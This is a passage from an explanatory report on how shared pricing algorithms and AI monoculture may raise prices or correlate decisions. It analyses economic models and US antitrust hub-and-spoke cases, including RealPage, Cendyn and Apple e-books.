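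The high price does better at 0.85 only because a seller who receives high-price advice usually has a rival who received it too. A seller who ignored the advice and charged the low price would still earn more. The comparison doesn't show this because it leaves out the case where only one seller changes its price.

High prices can persist once fidelity exceeds:

ρ = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r) ÷ r))

With r at 1.5, the model always ends up recommending the low price if fidelity is below about 0.79. Above that threshold, the result depends on the model's initial propensity to recommend the high price. At a fidelity of 0.85, a propensity that starts below 0.15 falls to zero, and one that starts higher moves towards 0.85. It stops there because, when nearly all the advice is to charge the high price, a seller told to charge the low price undercuts its rival and earns 3.5. At that propensity, both sellers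 charge the high price in about 61 percent of rounds. With perfect fidelity, the model ends up always recommending the high price.

Infrequent retraining makes high prices more likely when the model starts above the lower cut-off, because a large batch averages out the chance streaks that might have pushed it back towards competition. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations for each batch size, with a fidelity of 0.85 and an initial propensity of 0.5. Prices ended high in 15 percent of the simulations when the model was retrained after every round, and in all of them when it was retrained after every 64 rounds.

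### Do providers fit this model?

Some of Cao and Hu's assumptions are realistic. Rivals can use the same model, and firms have good reason to set a low temperature for pricing because they want consistent answers. The assumption that major updates arrive every six to twelve months is more doubtful, since Anthropic released several Claude models within a few months in 2026.

The hardest assumption to accept is that a provider retrains its model on sellers' profits. Cao and Hu cite a default setting that lets Google use Gemini conversations for training, Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms, and an xAI programme that gives developers credits for sharing data. A shop's pricing agent would normally run on a business account, so the xAI programme is the closest match of the three, but developers have to opt in to it. Collecting conversations is also very different from rewarding a model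 for high profits. Cao and Hu respond that a provider could infer success from whether sellers keep following the model's advice. But in a general-purpose model, that faint signal would be diluted by training data on many unrelated subjects.

An application vendor fits the assumption much better. The vendor in the pooled-data case already receives all six hotels' rates and occupancy, and it has a commercial reason to tune its product to increase their revenue.

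Cao and Hu also assume that the sellers, unlike Lee's agents, send no history with their requests. Different histories could lead the model to give rivals different advice. Cao and Hu analyze only two sellers and leave open whether more would weaken or strengthen the effect.

When the propensity is 0.5 and r is 1.5, the threshold fidelity of 0.79 corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 between the two sellers' recommendations, about six times the 0.053 that Xu and colleagues measured between agents on the same model. A correlation of 0.053 would be enough only if r were about 1.9, where a seller earns 3.9 by undercutting and 3.8 by not undercutting. This is only a rough comparison because Xu and colleagues removed the agents' common response to each order, which would count towards the correlation here.

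### An applicant rejected by every employer

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its main example, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The employers then hire in random order, each taking its top remaining candidate.

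If both employers use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, that employer might have spotted a strong candidate whom the algorithm had placed third. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each employer does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it.

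The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, the average quality of the hires is about 4 percent lower. In another with three employers, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They stress that monoculture is not always harmful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. But even when the average loss is small, a few people can still lose a lot.

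*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about four million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, using records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play online games. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none of them. The vendor turned down 42 percent of applications on average, so if the four decisions were independent, only about 3 percent of people would be turned down for all four. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, which was also more than chance would predict.

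For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The companies used a mixture of human and automated screening, and their rejections fitted the pattern expected from independent decisions. The earlier study covered only entry-level jobs and counted callbacks instead of recommendations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

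The pymetrics data also does not show that the repeated rejections were mistakes, because Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. Most positions did not share a model. The vendor usually trained a separate one on each client's own employees, but it reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of these models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. People who seemed unemployable were often just applying to the wrong few positions, with no way of knowing that.

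### Is "coordination" the right word?

These employers each rejected an applicant without knowing or caring what the others had decided. Their rejections, like the antique dealers' matching bids, were only correlated, so "coordination" is a misleading word for them. The applicant may feel as if the employers had circulated a blacklist, but that would require them to act together.

A shared model can even prevent coordination. *The Symmetry Trap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studies situations where two agents do best by choosing differently, like drivers who meet at a one-lane bridge. It proves that agents that start out identical and learn in the same way can get stuck choosing at random, so they sometimes clash. Language models don't always get stuck this way, since Jain and Kiran's two Gemini agents divided two products between them.

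The sellers in Cao and Hu's paper are a harder case. They never respond to each other directly, but after the model is retrained, one seller's results affect the advice the other receives. The paper was retitled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* in June 2026, and its new abstract no longer mentions collusion, although it still refers to "full price coordination". "Coordination" is a reasonable word here, but the company that retrains the model does the coordinating, and the sellers may not know about it.

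Firms can also coordinate through their choice of model. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) considers two firms that use algorithms to predict which customers need a discount. Suppose two ride-hailing apps each predict correctly 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, 4 percent of riders who cannot afford the full fare miss out on a discount from both apps, compared with 20 percent if the apps use the same model and make identical mistakes. Riders who would have paid the full fare also lose, because their chance of at least one accidental discount drops from 36 percent to 20 percent.

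When customers are sensitive to price, firms can earn more by making the same mistakes than by being accurate. In one example, two firms earn more with a shared model that is right 60 percent of the time than with separate models that are right 72 percent. Jo and colleagues think a firm that chooses the same model as its rival because that model is the best available is unlikely to break competition law. But they argue that if a firm knowingly picks a worse model to match its rival, a court could treat that as a plus factor. They add that firms can collude without any hub by deliberately making their algorithms alike.

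## The hub and the rim in antitrust law

In American courts, customers who believe that rivals fixed prices through a common supplier generally have to prove three things: that the supplier (the hub) had an agreement with each rival, that the rivals had an agreement with one another (the rim), and that the hub knowingly took part in the wider scheme. The first is usually easy to prove because the hub and each rival do business openly, and most of the litigation is about the rim.

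### A shared middleman is not enough

The standard example of spokes without a rim is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a fraud case. Simon Brown, the president of a lumber company, arranged government-insured home renovation loans for a 5 percent commission, knowing that his clients would spend the money on other things. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, and a jury convicted seven. But the borrowers belonged to at least eight separate groups, connected only through Brown.

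The Supreme Court reversed the convictions of the three borrowers who had appealed to it. The trial judge had told the jury to treat the loans as one conspiracy, in which each member's words and acts could count as evidence against the rest. A borrower who had lied on one application could therefore go to prison partly because of strangers' frauds. The justices approved a lower court's comparison with thieves who sell their loot to the same fence. Such thieves "do not by that fact alone become confederates", even if they all know that the buyer is a fence.

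Brown was still guilty, because each loan was a fraud in itself. In antitrust cases, the separate deals are usually lawful, like each petrol station's contract with Bob. Plaintiffs who cannot connect the spokes may therefore be able to prove only a set of ordinary contracts.

### What connected the spokes

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court found a rim without direct evidence that the rivals had spoken to one another. Interstate ran cinemas in six Texas cities and controlled nearly all first showings there. In July 1934 its manager, R. J. O'Donnell, wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to restrict later showings of films that had opened in its 40-cent cinemas. Other cinemas were to charge at least 25 cents for these films and not show them as part of a double feature. Most of the independent cinemas that held later showings charged 15 cents or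 less. If a distributor refused, Interstate would stop showing that distributor's films at top prices.

O'Donnell addressed every letter to all eight distributors, so each knew that its rivals had received the same demands. A distributor that complied alone risked losing the independent cinemas' business to the other seven, but if all eight complied, the cinemas would have few other places to get good films. With one minor exception, all eight accepted the demands for Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio. All eight refused a similar demand for the Rio Grande Valley, where a sister company of Interstate ran cinemas. The justices found no persuasive explanation for this pattern except an understanding among the distributors. They also drew an inference against the distributors for calling local managers as witnesses instead of the executives who had approved the deals.

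The majority added that the distributors did not need to have agreed among themselves beforehand. It was enough that they joined the plan "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". Rivals can therefore form a rim by separately accepting an invitation, as long as each knows that the plan depends on the others. Justice Roberts and two colleagues dissented, arguing that each distributor learned from the others' acceptances only what it had to offer to keep Interstate's business.

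The FTC had more direct evidence in its case against Toys "R" Us, a retailer that sold about a fifth of all toys in the United States. The company marked up toys by an average of 30 percent, compared with about 9 percent at warehouse clubs such as Costco. In 1992 it began pressing manufacturers to sell the clubs only special items and bundles, so that shoppers could not compare prices.

In *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Diane Wood (2000) describes how the retailer persuaded reluctant toy manufacturers to restrict sales to warehouse clubs. The manufacturers wanted the clubs' growing business and feared losing it to any rival that kept supplying the clubs. A Toys "R" Us executive testified to passing a message from one manufacturer to another: "I'll stop if they stop." The FTC found that at least seven manufacturers, including Mattel and Hasbro, joined on that condition.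 The retailer then handled their complaints about anyone who broke the arrangement. More than 90 percent of the Mattel toys that clubs bought in 1989 were regular items, and by 1993 none were. Costco's toy sales fell by 1.6 percent after the boycott took hold, while its total sales grew by 19.5 percent.

Apple's e-books case involved both a contract and messages among the publishers, who were the spokes. Amazon was selling many new bestsellers for $9.99, which publishers thought was too low. Before launching the iPad in 2010, Apple offered the largest publishers contracts that let them set their own prices, up to caps such as $12.99, while Apple kept 30 percent. If another retailer sold a book for less, the publisher had to match that price in Apple's store.

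A publisher would receive about $9 from each sale through Apple at $12.99, but only $7 at Amazon's price. Signing was therefore much more attractive if the publisher could also make Amazon give up control of its prices. A publisher that confronted Amazon alone risked retaliation, so each wanted to know what the others would do. Apple kept them informed about who was signing. Five publishers signed, and Amazon had to accept similar terms. According to the law firm Mintz's *Second Circuit Continues the Ebook Saga by Affirming Apple's Role* (2015), the appeals court held that Apple's contracts were vertical, meaning they ran between a supplier and a retailer, but formed part of a horizontal conspiracy among the publishers.

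### Inferring a rim from what rivals do

Few plaintiffs have a letter with eight names on it or an executive who admits to passing messages. Most have to rely on parallel conduct and plus factors, and the conduct must actually be parallel. In *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), some lenders refused a business credit, some reduced its credit and others increased it. The Third Circuit held that such different responses did not suggest a common plan.

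The most important plus factor in hub cases is conduct that makes sense for a firm only if its rivals do the same. Suppose four bakeries each earn $1,000 a month by supplying a discount shop, and a supermarket asks them to stop. A bakery that stopped alone would lose $1,000 a month, and the other three would take its shelf space. If all four stop in the same week, each has probably received some assurance that the others would stop too.

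The inference is much weaker if each bakery also earns $5,000 a month from the supermarket, which threatens to drop any bakery that keeps supplying the discount shop. Each bakery would then give up $1,000 to keep $5,000, whatever the other three did. Their conduct is just as parallel as before, but the threat can explain it without a rim.

Guitar buyers lost a case in the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, for this reason. In *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015), they alleged that Guitar Center, the largest American chain of instrument shops, had organised a conspiracy among manufacturers such as Fender, Gibson and Yamaha. Each manufacturer had adopted a policy that stopped retailers from advertising its instruments below a minimum price. They also attended the same trade association meetings. But they had adopted their policies over several years,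 and each had its own reason to please Guitar Center, its biggest customer. Two of the three judges decided that the meetings gave the manufacturers an opportunity to conspire but did not suggest that they had.

The Third Circuit reached a similar result in *Howard Hess Dental Laboratories v. Dentsply* (2010), where the hub was a supplier. Dentsply, the leading maker of artificial teeth, barred its dealers from taking on competing brands. Dental laboratories, which bought the teeth, alleged that Dentsply and the dealers had conspired to exclude other manufacturers and keep prices high. The court assumed that the laboratories had identified a hub and spokes, but found no factual allegations of an agreement among the dealers. A dealer that wanted to keep selling the leading brand had reason to accept Dentsply's terms even without such an agreement.

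Toys "R" Us made the same argument, and it persuaded one FTC commissioner. The *Opinion of Commissioner Orson Swindle* found strong evidence of a deal between the retailer and each manufacturer but little evidence of a deal among the manufacturers. The retailer bought about 30 percent of the large toy companies' output, so each had good reason to obey. Wood accepted that some of the evidence supported this reading. The appeals court still upheld the FTC's decision, because it only had to decide whether the FTC's inference was permissible, and the messages gave the inference enough support.

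How much evidence a plaintiff needs also depends on the stage of the case. To avoid early dismissal, a complaint must allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and the complaints by the laboratories and the guitar buyers did not. Later, a plaintiff who relies on circumstantial evidence needs some that "tends to exclude the possibility" of independent action. The plaintiff does not have to rule out every innocent explanation, and Wood calls a demand for complete certainty absurd.

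Courts and economists disagree about whether sharing confidential data with a common supplier is a plus factor. Plaintiffs argue that no firm would hand over its prices and sales figures unless its rivals did too. In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, the economist Harrington (2026) doubts this where a company uses the data to recommend prices. A firm that receives only recommendations probably can't work out its rivals' figures. It might also share its data because the company is better at setting prices, even if no rival signs up. The Third Circuit, ruling six months later on the Atlantic City hotel software, thought that firms rarely have a legitimate reason to give competitors the benefit of such data in the way the plaintiffs alleged. Harrington's argument depends on whether the service would be worth buying for a firm whose rivals did not use it, which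 a court could investigate.

Harrington also proposes a price test. His analysis predicts that subscribers' prices will rise as more of their competitors subscribe if they have an agreement, and that their average price will stay the same if they don't. Economists can sometimes run this test on public data before a lawsuit starts. But in Cao and Hu's theoretical analysis, described earlier, sellers who share a model can end up with high prices without an agreement, so a price rise alone would be weak evidence of a rim.

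### If there is no rim

In the guitar case, the Ninth Circuit explained that a hub-and-spoke conspiracy is a collection of vertical and horizontal agreements, which a court should assess separately. Without a horizontal agreement, courts usually judge each vertical agreement between the hub and a spoke under the rule of reason.

A rule-of-reason case is harder to bring, but a hub can still lose it. The FTC decided that the deals between Toys "R" Us and individual manufacturers would have been illegal even without the boycott agreement. The retailer argued that the clubs were free-riding, because it paid to advertise toys and stock them early in the year, and the clubs sold the same toys for less. The FTC found that manufacturers had paid for nearly all the advertising, including all but $750,000 of the $199 million spent in 1994. Commissioner Swindle, who saw no agreement among the manufacturers,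 agreed that the separate deals broke the law.

The justices in *Interstate Circuit* likewise held that each distributor's contract with Interstate was by itself an unreasonable restraint. The contracts forced some independent cinemas to raise their prices by as much as 150 percent. In both cases the hub was a powerful customer that used its contracts to weaken its own competitors. A hub that merely sells a useful service to several rivals would face a much lower risk of liability under the rule of reason.

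### The hub's own liability

If plaintiffs prove a rim, a hub that knowingly helped to create it is liable along with the spokes, even though it does not compete with them. In *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), Apple argued that its contracts with publishers were vertical, so the court should judge its conduct under the rule of reason even if the publishers had fixed prices among themselves. The majority disagreed and applied the per se rule to Apple as well as to the publishers, because the conspiracy Apple had joined was an agreement to raise e-book prices.

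Judge Dennis Jacobs, in a dissent, described Apple as a "vertical enabler" of the publishers' conspiracy and would have applied the rule of reason. Under that rule, Apple would have won, because it brought competition to a market that Amazon dominated. This argument has some force, since a new retailer normally benefits readers. But the district court had found that Apple organised the conspiracy partly to avoid competing with Amazon on price. Without price competition, readers had much less to gain from a new retailer.

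The majority's approach can be very expensive for a hub. Under American law, each conspirator can owe three times the whole group's overcharge in a private lawsuit and cannot make the others contribute. If several petrol stations used Bob, the consultant, to overcharge drivers by $1 million, he could owe $3 million even if his fees came to $20,000. Apple agreed to pay $450 million if its appeals failed, which they did in 2016 when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Courts and the FTC can also restrict a hub's future conduct. The FTC barred Toys "R" Us from even asking suppliers about their sales to discounters.

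The hub's knowledge is essential. In *Second Circuit Affirms Apple's Liability* (2015), the U.S. Department of Justice said the decision confirmed that a company may not "knowingly participate in a price-fixing conspiracy". Apple knew that the publishers wanted higher prices and needed to act together. A printer that unwittingly produced the publishers' matching price lists would also have helped them, but without sharing their aim.

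Conversely, Harrington notes that a company that recommends prices might raise them for all its clients without their request, approval or knowledge. The hub would then know what was happening, but the clients would have no agreement with one another, so neither the hub nor the clients would be liable under this theory.

### Why a supplier would join

Rivals have a reason to want higher prices, but their supplier usually has a reason to oppose them, because shops that charge more sell less and so order less. *Analyzing Economic Incentives in "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracies* (Saravia and Gilbert, 2026) explains that a hub with a monopoly normally gains nothing from a cartel among the firms it deals with, because it can already take the full monopoly profit.

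For example, suppose that shoppers buy 100 lamps a week if lamps are free and one fewer for each dollar of the price. A single manufacturer with no costs supplies shops that add no markup because they compete so hard. The manufacturer earns the most by charging $50, which sells 50 lamps and brings in $2,500. If the shops form a cartel and charge $60, they sell 40 lamps and share $400. The manufacturer's income falls by $500 to $2,000, so the shops' $400 is not enough to compensate it.

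Now suppose the shops could buy lamps elsewhere for $10, so the manufacturer can charge no more than that. Without a cartel, the shops sell 90 lamps at $10 and the manufacturer earns $900. With a cartel price of $55, the shops sell 45 lamps and make a combined profit of $2,025, while the manufacturer earns $450. If the shops pay the manufacturer $600 to organise the cartel, both sides are better off. The shops could also threaten to buy from another manufacturer if it refuses. Saravia and Gilbert describe these two motives as sharing the profits and avoiding punishment.

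A hub can share in the profits in several ways. In a lawsuit against insurance brokers, buyers of insurance alleged that one broker had arranged for insurers to submit sham bids so that each could keep its existing customers. The insurers allegedly paid the broker extra commission in return. Masco, an insulation contractor, allegedly helped insulation manufacturers coordinate a price increase in exchange for their agreement to charge its competitors more than they charged Masco. Both accounts are allegations, but they show how a hub can profit even when prices rise.

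The motives in the toy case are harder to explain. Saravia and Gilbert point out that if the threats from Toys "R" Us were strong enough to control each manufacturer, the retailer did not need a rim. If the threats were too weak, the manufacturers could have coordinated to resist rather than to comply. Toys "R" Us would have lost a lot of money by dropping Mattel, whose toys children asked for by name. Perhaps the manufacturers also expected to benefit, because cheap toys at the clubs could have pushed down prices in every other shop. That would help explain why they cared so much about one another's promises.

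A company that sells pricing advice does not lose orders when its clients raise their prices, so it has less reason to object to a cartel. It may also have little reason to organise one. Saravia and Gilbert argue that if clients pay a flat subscription, the company earns more by signing up more of them than by raising their profits. A new client would often earn more by undercutting the cartel than by joining it, so a company that wants its business has a reason to help it undercut. The incentive to collude is stronger if the company's fee depends on its clients' extra profit.

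A pricing company that organised a cartel would probably be good at it. A manufacturer can suggest a retail price, but Harrington observes that a pricing company can adjust its recommendations as demand changes and set different prices for different customers. It can quickly spot cheating because it receives its clients' actual prices, and it can punish cheats by withdrawing its service.

The quality of the service can help hold the cartel together too. Suppose a hotel could earn an extra $80 a night by leaving the service and undercutting its rivals. It will stay and charge the inflated price if the company's demand forecasts are worth $100 a night to it, but leave if they are worth only $50. A better product therefore allows the company to recommend a higher markup. It also gives the company a stronger defence in court, because clients have a legitimate reason to pay for the service.

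### Two ways to share a law firm

Suppose that three plumbing companies in one town use the same lawyer. The lawyer drafts their customer contracts, sees what each charges for a visit and advises all three to add the same late-payment fee. All three add it. Each would have hired the lawyer and added the fee whatever the other two did, and none has asked about the others. The lawyer knows a great deal about all three businesses, but the companies, like Brown's borrowers, have a hub and no rim.

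Now suppose each owner tells the lawyer, "I'll charge $120 a visit if the other two will," and asks the lawyer to propose that price to them. The lawyer does so and reports back that everyone has accepted. The owners have never met, but they now have an agreement, which the lawyer knowingly arranged. All four have broken the law, even if one plumber quietly charges $110 the following week, because prices "are fixed when they are agreed upon", as the Third Circuit put it, quoting an older case.

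## Pricing-software vendors as hubs

Pricing-software vendors are in much the same position as the plumbers' lawyer. A vendor receives confidential figures from several competitors and recommends a price to each, and the clients may or may not have an understanding that all of them will follow the advice. Since at least 2022, renters and hotel guests have sued vendors and their clients under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The results have depended heavily on whether the plaintiffs could allege that the software used one client's confidential data to advise another.

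### Software that recommends rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2023 a federal court in Tennessee refused to dismiss a lawsuit by renters. The court described a system in which RealPage pools its clients' sensitive data on prices and supply and uses an algorithm to recommend a rent to each client. It said the landlords agree to set their rents this way and "reasonably believe that their competitors are using the same data and methods".

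The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who quotes this passage in an essay on AI and cartels, thinks the landlords' agreement to set prices is the decisive part. If Bob, the petrol stations' consultant, collects everyone's prices and sends each station a summary, that is an information exchange, which is often lawful. If he also gets each station to commit to charging the price he recommends, Hovenkamp would call it price fixing.

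Yardi, another vendor, sells a rent-setting tool called RENTmaximizer. Renters alleged in a federal court in Seattle that landlords gave Yardi confidential information, knowing the tool would use it to calculate their competitors' rents. The court let the renters pursue a per se claim in 2024, according to *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a comparison of the hotel cases by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Under a per se claim, if the renters prove an agreement, the defendants cannot justify it by pointing to its benefits.

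### What RealPage may still do with data

The U.S. Justice Department brought its own case against RealPage in 2024, claiming in part that the sharing of information was itself unlawful. The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025, and a judge approved it the following May, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The settlement included no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ Settles RealPage Case* (2025), but it is the most detailed guide so far to what the department will accept from a vendor.

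The Justice Department distinguishes between using data to calculate a rent and using it to train the model. When a landlord asks RealPage's software what to charge for a two-bedroom flat, the software may not use the current, nonpublic rents of the building next door. But RealPage may train the model on competitors' nonpublic data if the data is at least twelve months old and does not come from active leases.

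The model is also not allowed to estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. It could learn that rents across Texas rise in summer, but not that tenants in one part of Dallas will pay $100 more. Rents change slowly, so a neighbouring building's rent from last year is a fairly good guide to its rent today. Without the limit, a model trained on old leases could still learn local prices from competing landlords.

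Under the other terms, RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned competitors' prices. It must stop surveying the market for sensitive information and stop discussing pricing strategies at client meetings. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, as Reuters reported in *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). According to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026), a group that favours stronger enforcement criticised the settlement, but the government told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem.

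In July 2026 the department reached another settlement, with Willow Bridge, a property manager that had used RealPage. According to the department's press release, which Hovenkamp quotes, Willow Bridge and other landlords shared sensitive data through RealPage and also spoke to one another directly about rents, pricing strategies and the software's settings. Hovenkamp explains that the settlement goes beyond price fixing and restricts the exchange of pricing information itself.

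The landlords' direct conversations about how to set up the software make the RealPage litigation a weaker precedent against a vendor whose clients never talk to each other. Those conversations connect the landlords independently of the vendor, so a court could infer a rim, or agreement among the landlords, even if the software pooled none of their data.

Buying data is less of a problem. A decree the Justice Department (2026) filed in the same case on July 6 states that information does not become nonpublic or competitively sensitive just because a third party sells it by subscription.

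### Las Vegas hotels and separate licences

The two federal appeals courts that have ruled on pricing software both heard cases involving the same vendor, Cendyn. Its program GuestRev recommends a rate for each hotel room at least once a day. A hotel can put GuestRev on "autopilot", which uploads the recommended rates directly into the hotel's booking system. Another Cendyn tool, RevCaster, collects competitors' public prices.

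In the first case, guests sued several companies that run hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. Judge Carlos Bea's Ninth Circuit opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) lists when some of them began using the pricing software: Caesars in 2004, Wynn in 2008, Treasure Island by around 2010 and two more by 2014. The guests alleged that each hotel gave Cendyn confidential data, but not that Cendyn used one hotel's data in its recommendations to another.

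The guests originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its advice. The trial judge found too few facts to suggest such an agreement, or rim, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal. Their remaining argument was that Cendyn's separate licences with the hotels had together raised prices, so the court should examine the licences under the rule of reason.

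Bea rejected this argument because nothing in a licence restricted competition for guests. The hotel had to pay and Cendyn had to supply the software, but the hotel could ignore the recommendations and could also use other vendors. Bea compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for late check-out, but each would have as much incentive as before to compete for guests. He added that, under the guests' rule, a hotel could have to defend its room prices in court because it had hired someone to paint the dining room.

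These comparisons are imperfect, since neither a painter nor a research firm tells a hotel what to charge. But the guests' rule would still have been very broad, exposing any supplier with several competing customers to a lawsuit whenever those customers' prices rose.

Footnotes limit the decision considerably. Bea wrote that the analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. He warned that hotels would not escape liability just because the recommendations were optional, since competitors can agree to follow optional advice. He left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives an outside company binding control over its prices.

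In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case before a larger panel of judges, according to Law360's case page, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026. The hotel guests had argued that the Ninth Circuit should have weighed the combined effect of all the licences, according to *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (Arcieri, 2026).

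### Atlantic City hotels and pooled data

*Cornish-Adebiyi*, which supplied the facts for the pooled-data case, concerned six casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The trial judge dismissed the guests' complaint for lack of a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The judge reasoned that the hotels had signed up for Cendyn's software over a span of fourteen years, that they could still override it, and that the complaint did not adequately allege that Cendyn pooled their data. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on July 29, 2026.

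The appeals judges gave the most weight to the alleged pooling of data. Each hotel allegedly knew that its recommended rates drew on its rivals' nonpublic figures, and knew that the others knew this too. Cendyn had also allegedly told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, they could achieve much higher prices than they could separately. If that is true, Cendyn's message resembles O'Donnell's letter to the eight film distributors, because each hotel learned from it that the plan depended on its rivals.

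The Third Circuit also gave weight to the allegation that the hotels followed 90 percent of the recommendations. Cendyn allegedly reserved overrides for "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it used them. The judges thought this supported an inference of agreement, but accepted that a claim might fail if hotels routinely departed from the recommended rates.

A high acceptance rate is weak evidence on its own. The Las Vegas guests cited the same 90 percent figure, from Cendyn's marketing, and Bea pointed out that a hotel may accept recommendations because it trusts them or wants to save time. The rules for overriding recommendations could be stronger evidence, depending on who sets them. Many companies stop junior staff from changing prices without permission, but it would be much more suspicious if Cendyn decided when a hotel could reject the software's recommendations.

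The third main reason was a break with earlier pricing. Casino-hotels traditionally sold rooms cheaply to bring in gamblers. The complaint alleged that between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more per room, which together would raise room revenue by about 19 percent.

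A hotel with empty rooms, acting alone, should have been tempted to cut its rates to fill them and win gamblers from its rivals. The Third Circuit reasoned that the hotels could keep their rates up only if each was confident that the others would do the same, and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation". Cendyn's former head of data science had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and the company allegedly led discussions among hotel executives on how to avoid price wars.

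Other explanations are possible. Inflation probably accounts for part of the increase by 2022. State reports that the judges cite show that gambling's share of industry revenue fell from about 72 percent in 2017 to 55 percent in 2019, while rooms' share rose from 11 to 19 percent. Higher room rates would themselves cause some of that shift, but a hotel that depends less on gambling also has less reason to sell rooms cheaply. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, did not fit the pattern. Its rates showed no clear trend, and it mostly filled more rooms over time.

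The guests claimed that all the hotels were using the software by mid-2018 and then kept following it as rates rose together. The Third Circuit said they were not claiming that the conspiracy began with the contracts, which the hotels had signed over fourteen years. The judges added that AI tools improve, so a program might become able to coordinate prices years after a hotel first installs it.

The decision only allows the lawsuit to continue, and the judges stressed that they had reached no conclusion about how Cendyn's software works. The guests can now demand documents and testimony, but they will need evidence of an agreement to win. If Cendyn turns out to have kept each hotel's data separate, they will lose their best support for a rim. That is a real possibility, since the guests in Las Vegas sued over the same software without alleging that it pooled data.

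### How far the two appeals conflict

Law firms disagree about whether the rulings can stand together. Alston & Bird (2026) considers them a split between the circuits, while Arnold & Porter finds them largely reconcilable. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims can survive if plaintiffs allege that the vendor pooled confidential data, and fail otherwise. The main rulings fit that description:

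| Case | What the plaintiffs alleged about confidential data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage, Tennessee, 2023 | The vendor pooled landlords' data to recommend rents | Went ahead |
| Yardi, Washington, 2024 | The vendor used landlords' data to set competitors' rents | Went ahead, with a per se claim |
| *Gibson*, Ninth Circuit, 2025 | Hotels supplied data, but no claim that the vendor used it for rivals | Dismissed |
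| *Dai v. SAS*, California, 2025 | Hotels supplied data, but too few facts to show pooling | Dismissed |
| *Cornish-Adebiyi*, Third Circuit, 2026 | The vendor pooled hotels' data to recommend rates | Revived on appeal |

The two appeals do not conflict on the most important question, which is whether the hotels had agreed with one another, forming the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The Ninth Circuit never decided that question for the Las Vegas hotels because the guests had dropped the claim. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* therefore describes the Atlantic City decision as the first by an appeals court to directly address what a complaint about a hub-and-spoke pricing algorithm must contain.

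The two courts do differ on whether a shift from filling rooms to maximising profit suggests collusion, which could decide later cases. The Las Vegas guests complained that Cendyn had taught hotels to make this shift. Judge Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in it, since every firm is supposed to maximise profit. The Third Circuit treated a similar change in Atlantic City as a sign of collusion. Which view is better probably depends on whether a hotel could have earned more by undercutting its rivals, including what the extra guests would have spent in the casino.

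Courts disagree more sharply about how much plaintiffs must know about the software before they sue. *California Court Dismisses Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (Inside Class Actions, 2025) explains that the judge in *Dai* wanted facts showing that a hotel's data came out of the algorithm as well as going in. The Third Circuit thought it unfair to expect guests to explain a vendor's secret software before they could see any of the vendor's documents. It also observed that dynamic pricing algorithms "tend to rely on the collective input of data". Plaintiffs could repeat that generalisation about almost any vendor, including one that keeps its clients' data separate.

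A Supreme Court ruling could settle the matter. In August 2026, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues wrote in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that they expected the Atlantic City defendants to ask the court to hear their case. They thought the justices might be interested because two cases involving the same vendor had opposite results, and because the Justice Department had supported the plaintiffs in both, across the Biden and Trump administrations. But the court generally prefers cases with fully developed facts, and it often waits for more appeals courts to rule first.

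### Following advice and agreeing to follow it

Hovenkamp thinks the Ninth Circuit's approach in *Gibson* was "quite wrong". The Sherman Act requires an agreement but does not specify who has to make it. If every hotel separately promises the vendor to charge the recommended rate, the vendor can run a cartel even though no hotel has promised anything to another. A vendor with everyone's costs, prices and sales could also calculate the cartel price better than the hotels could.

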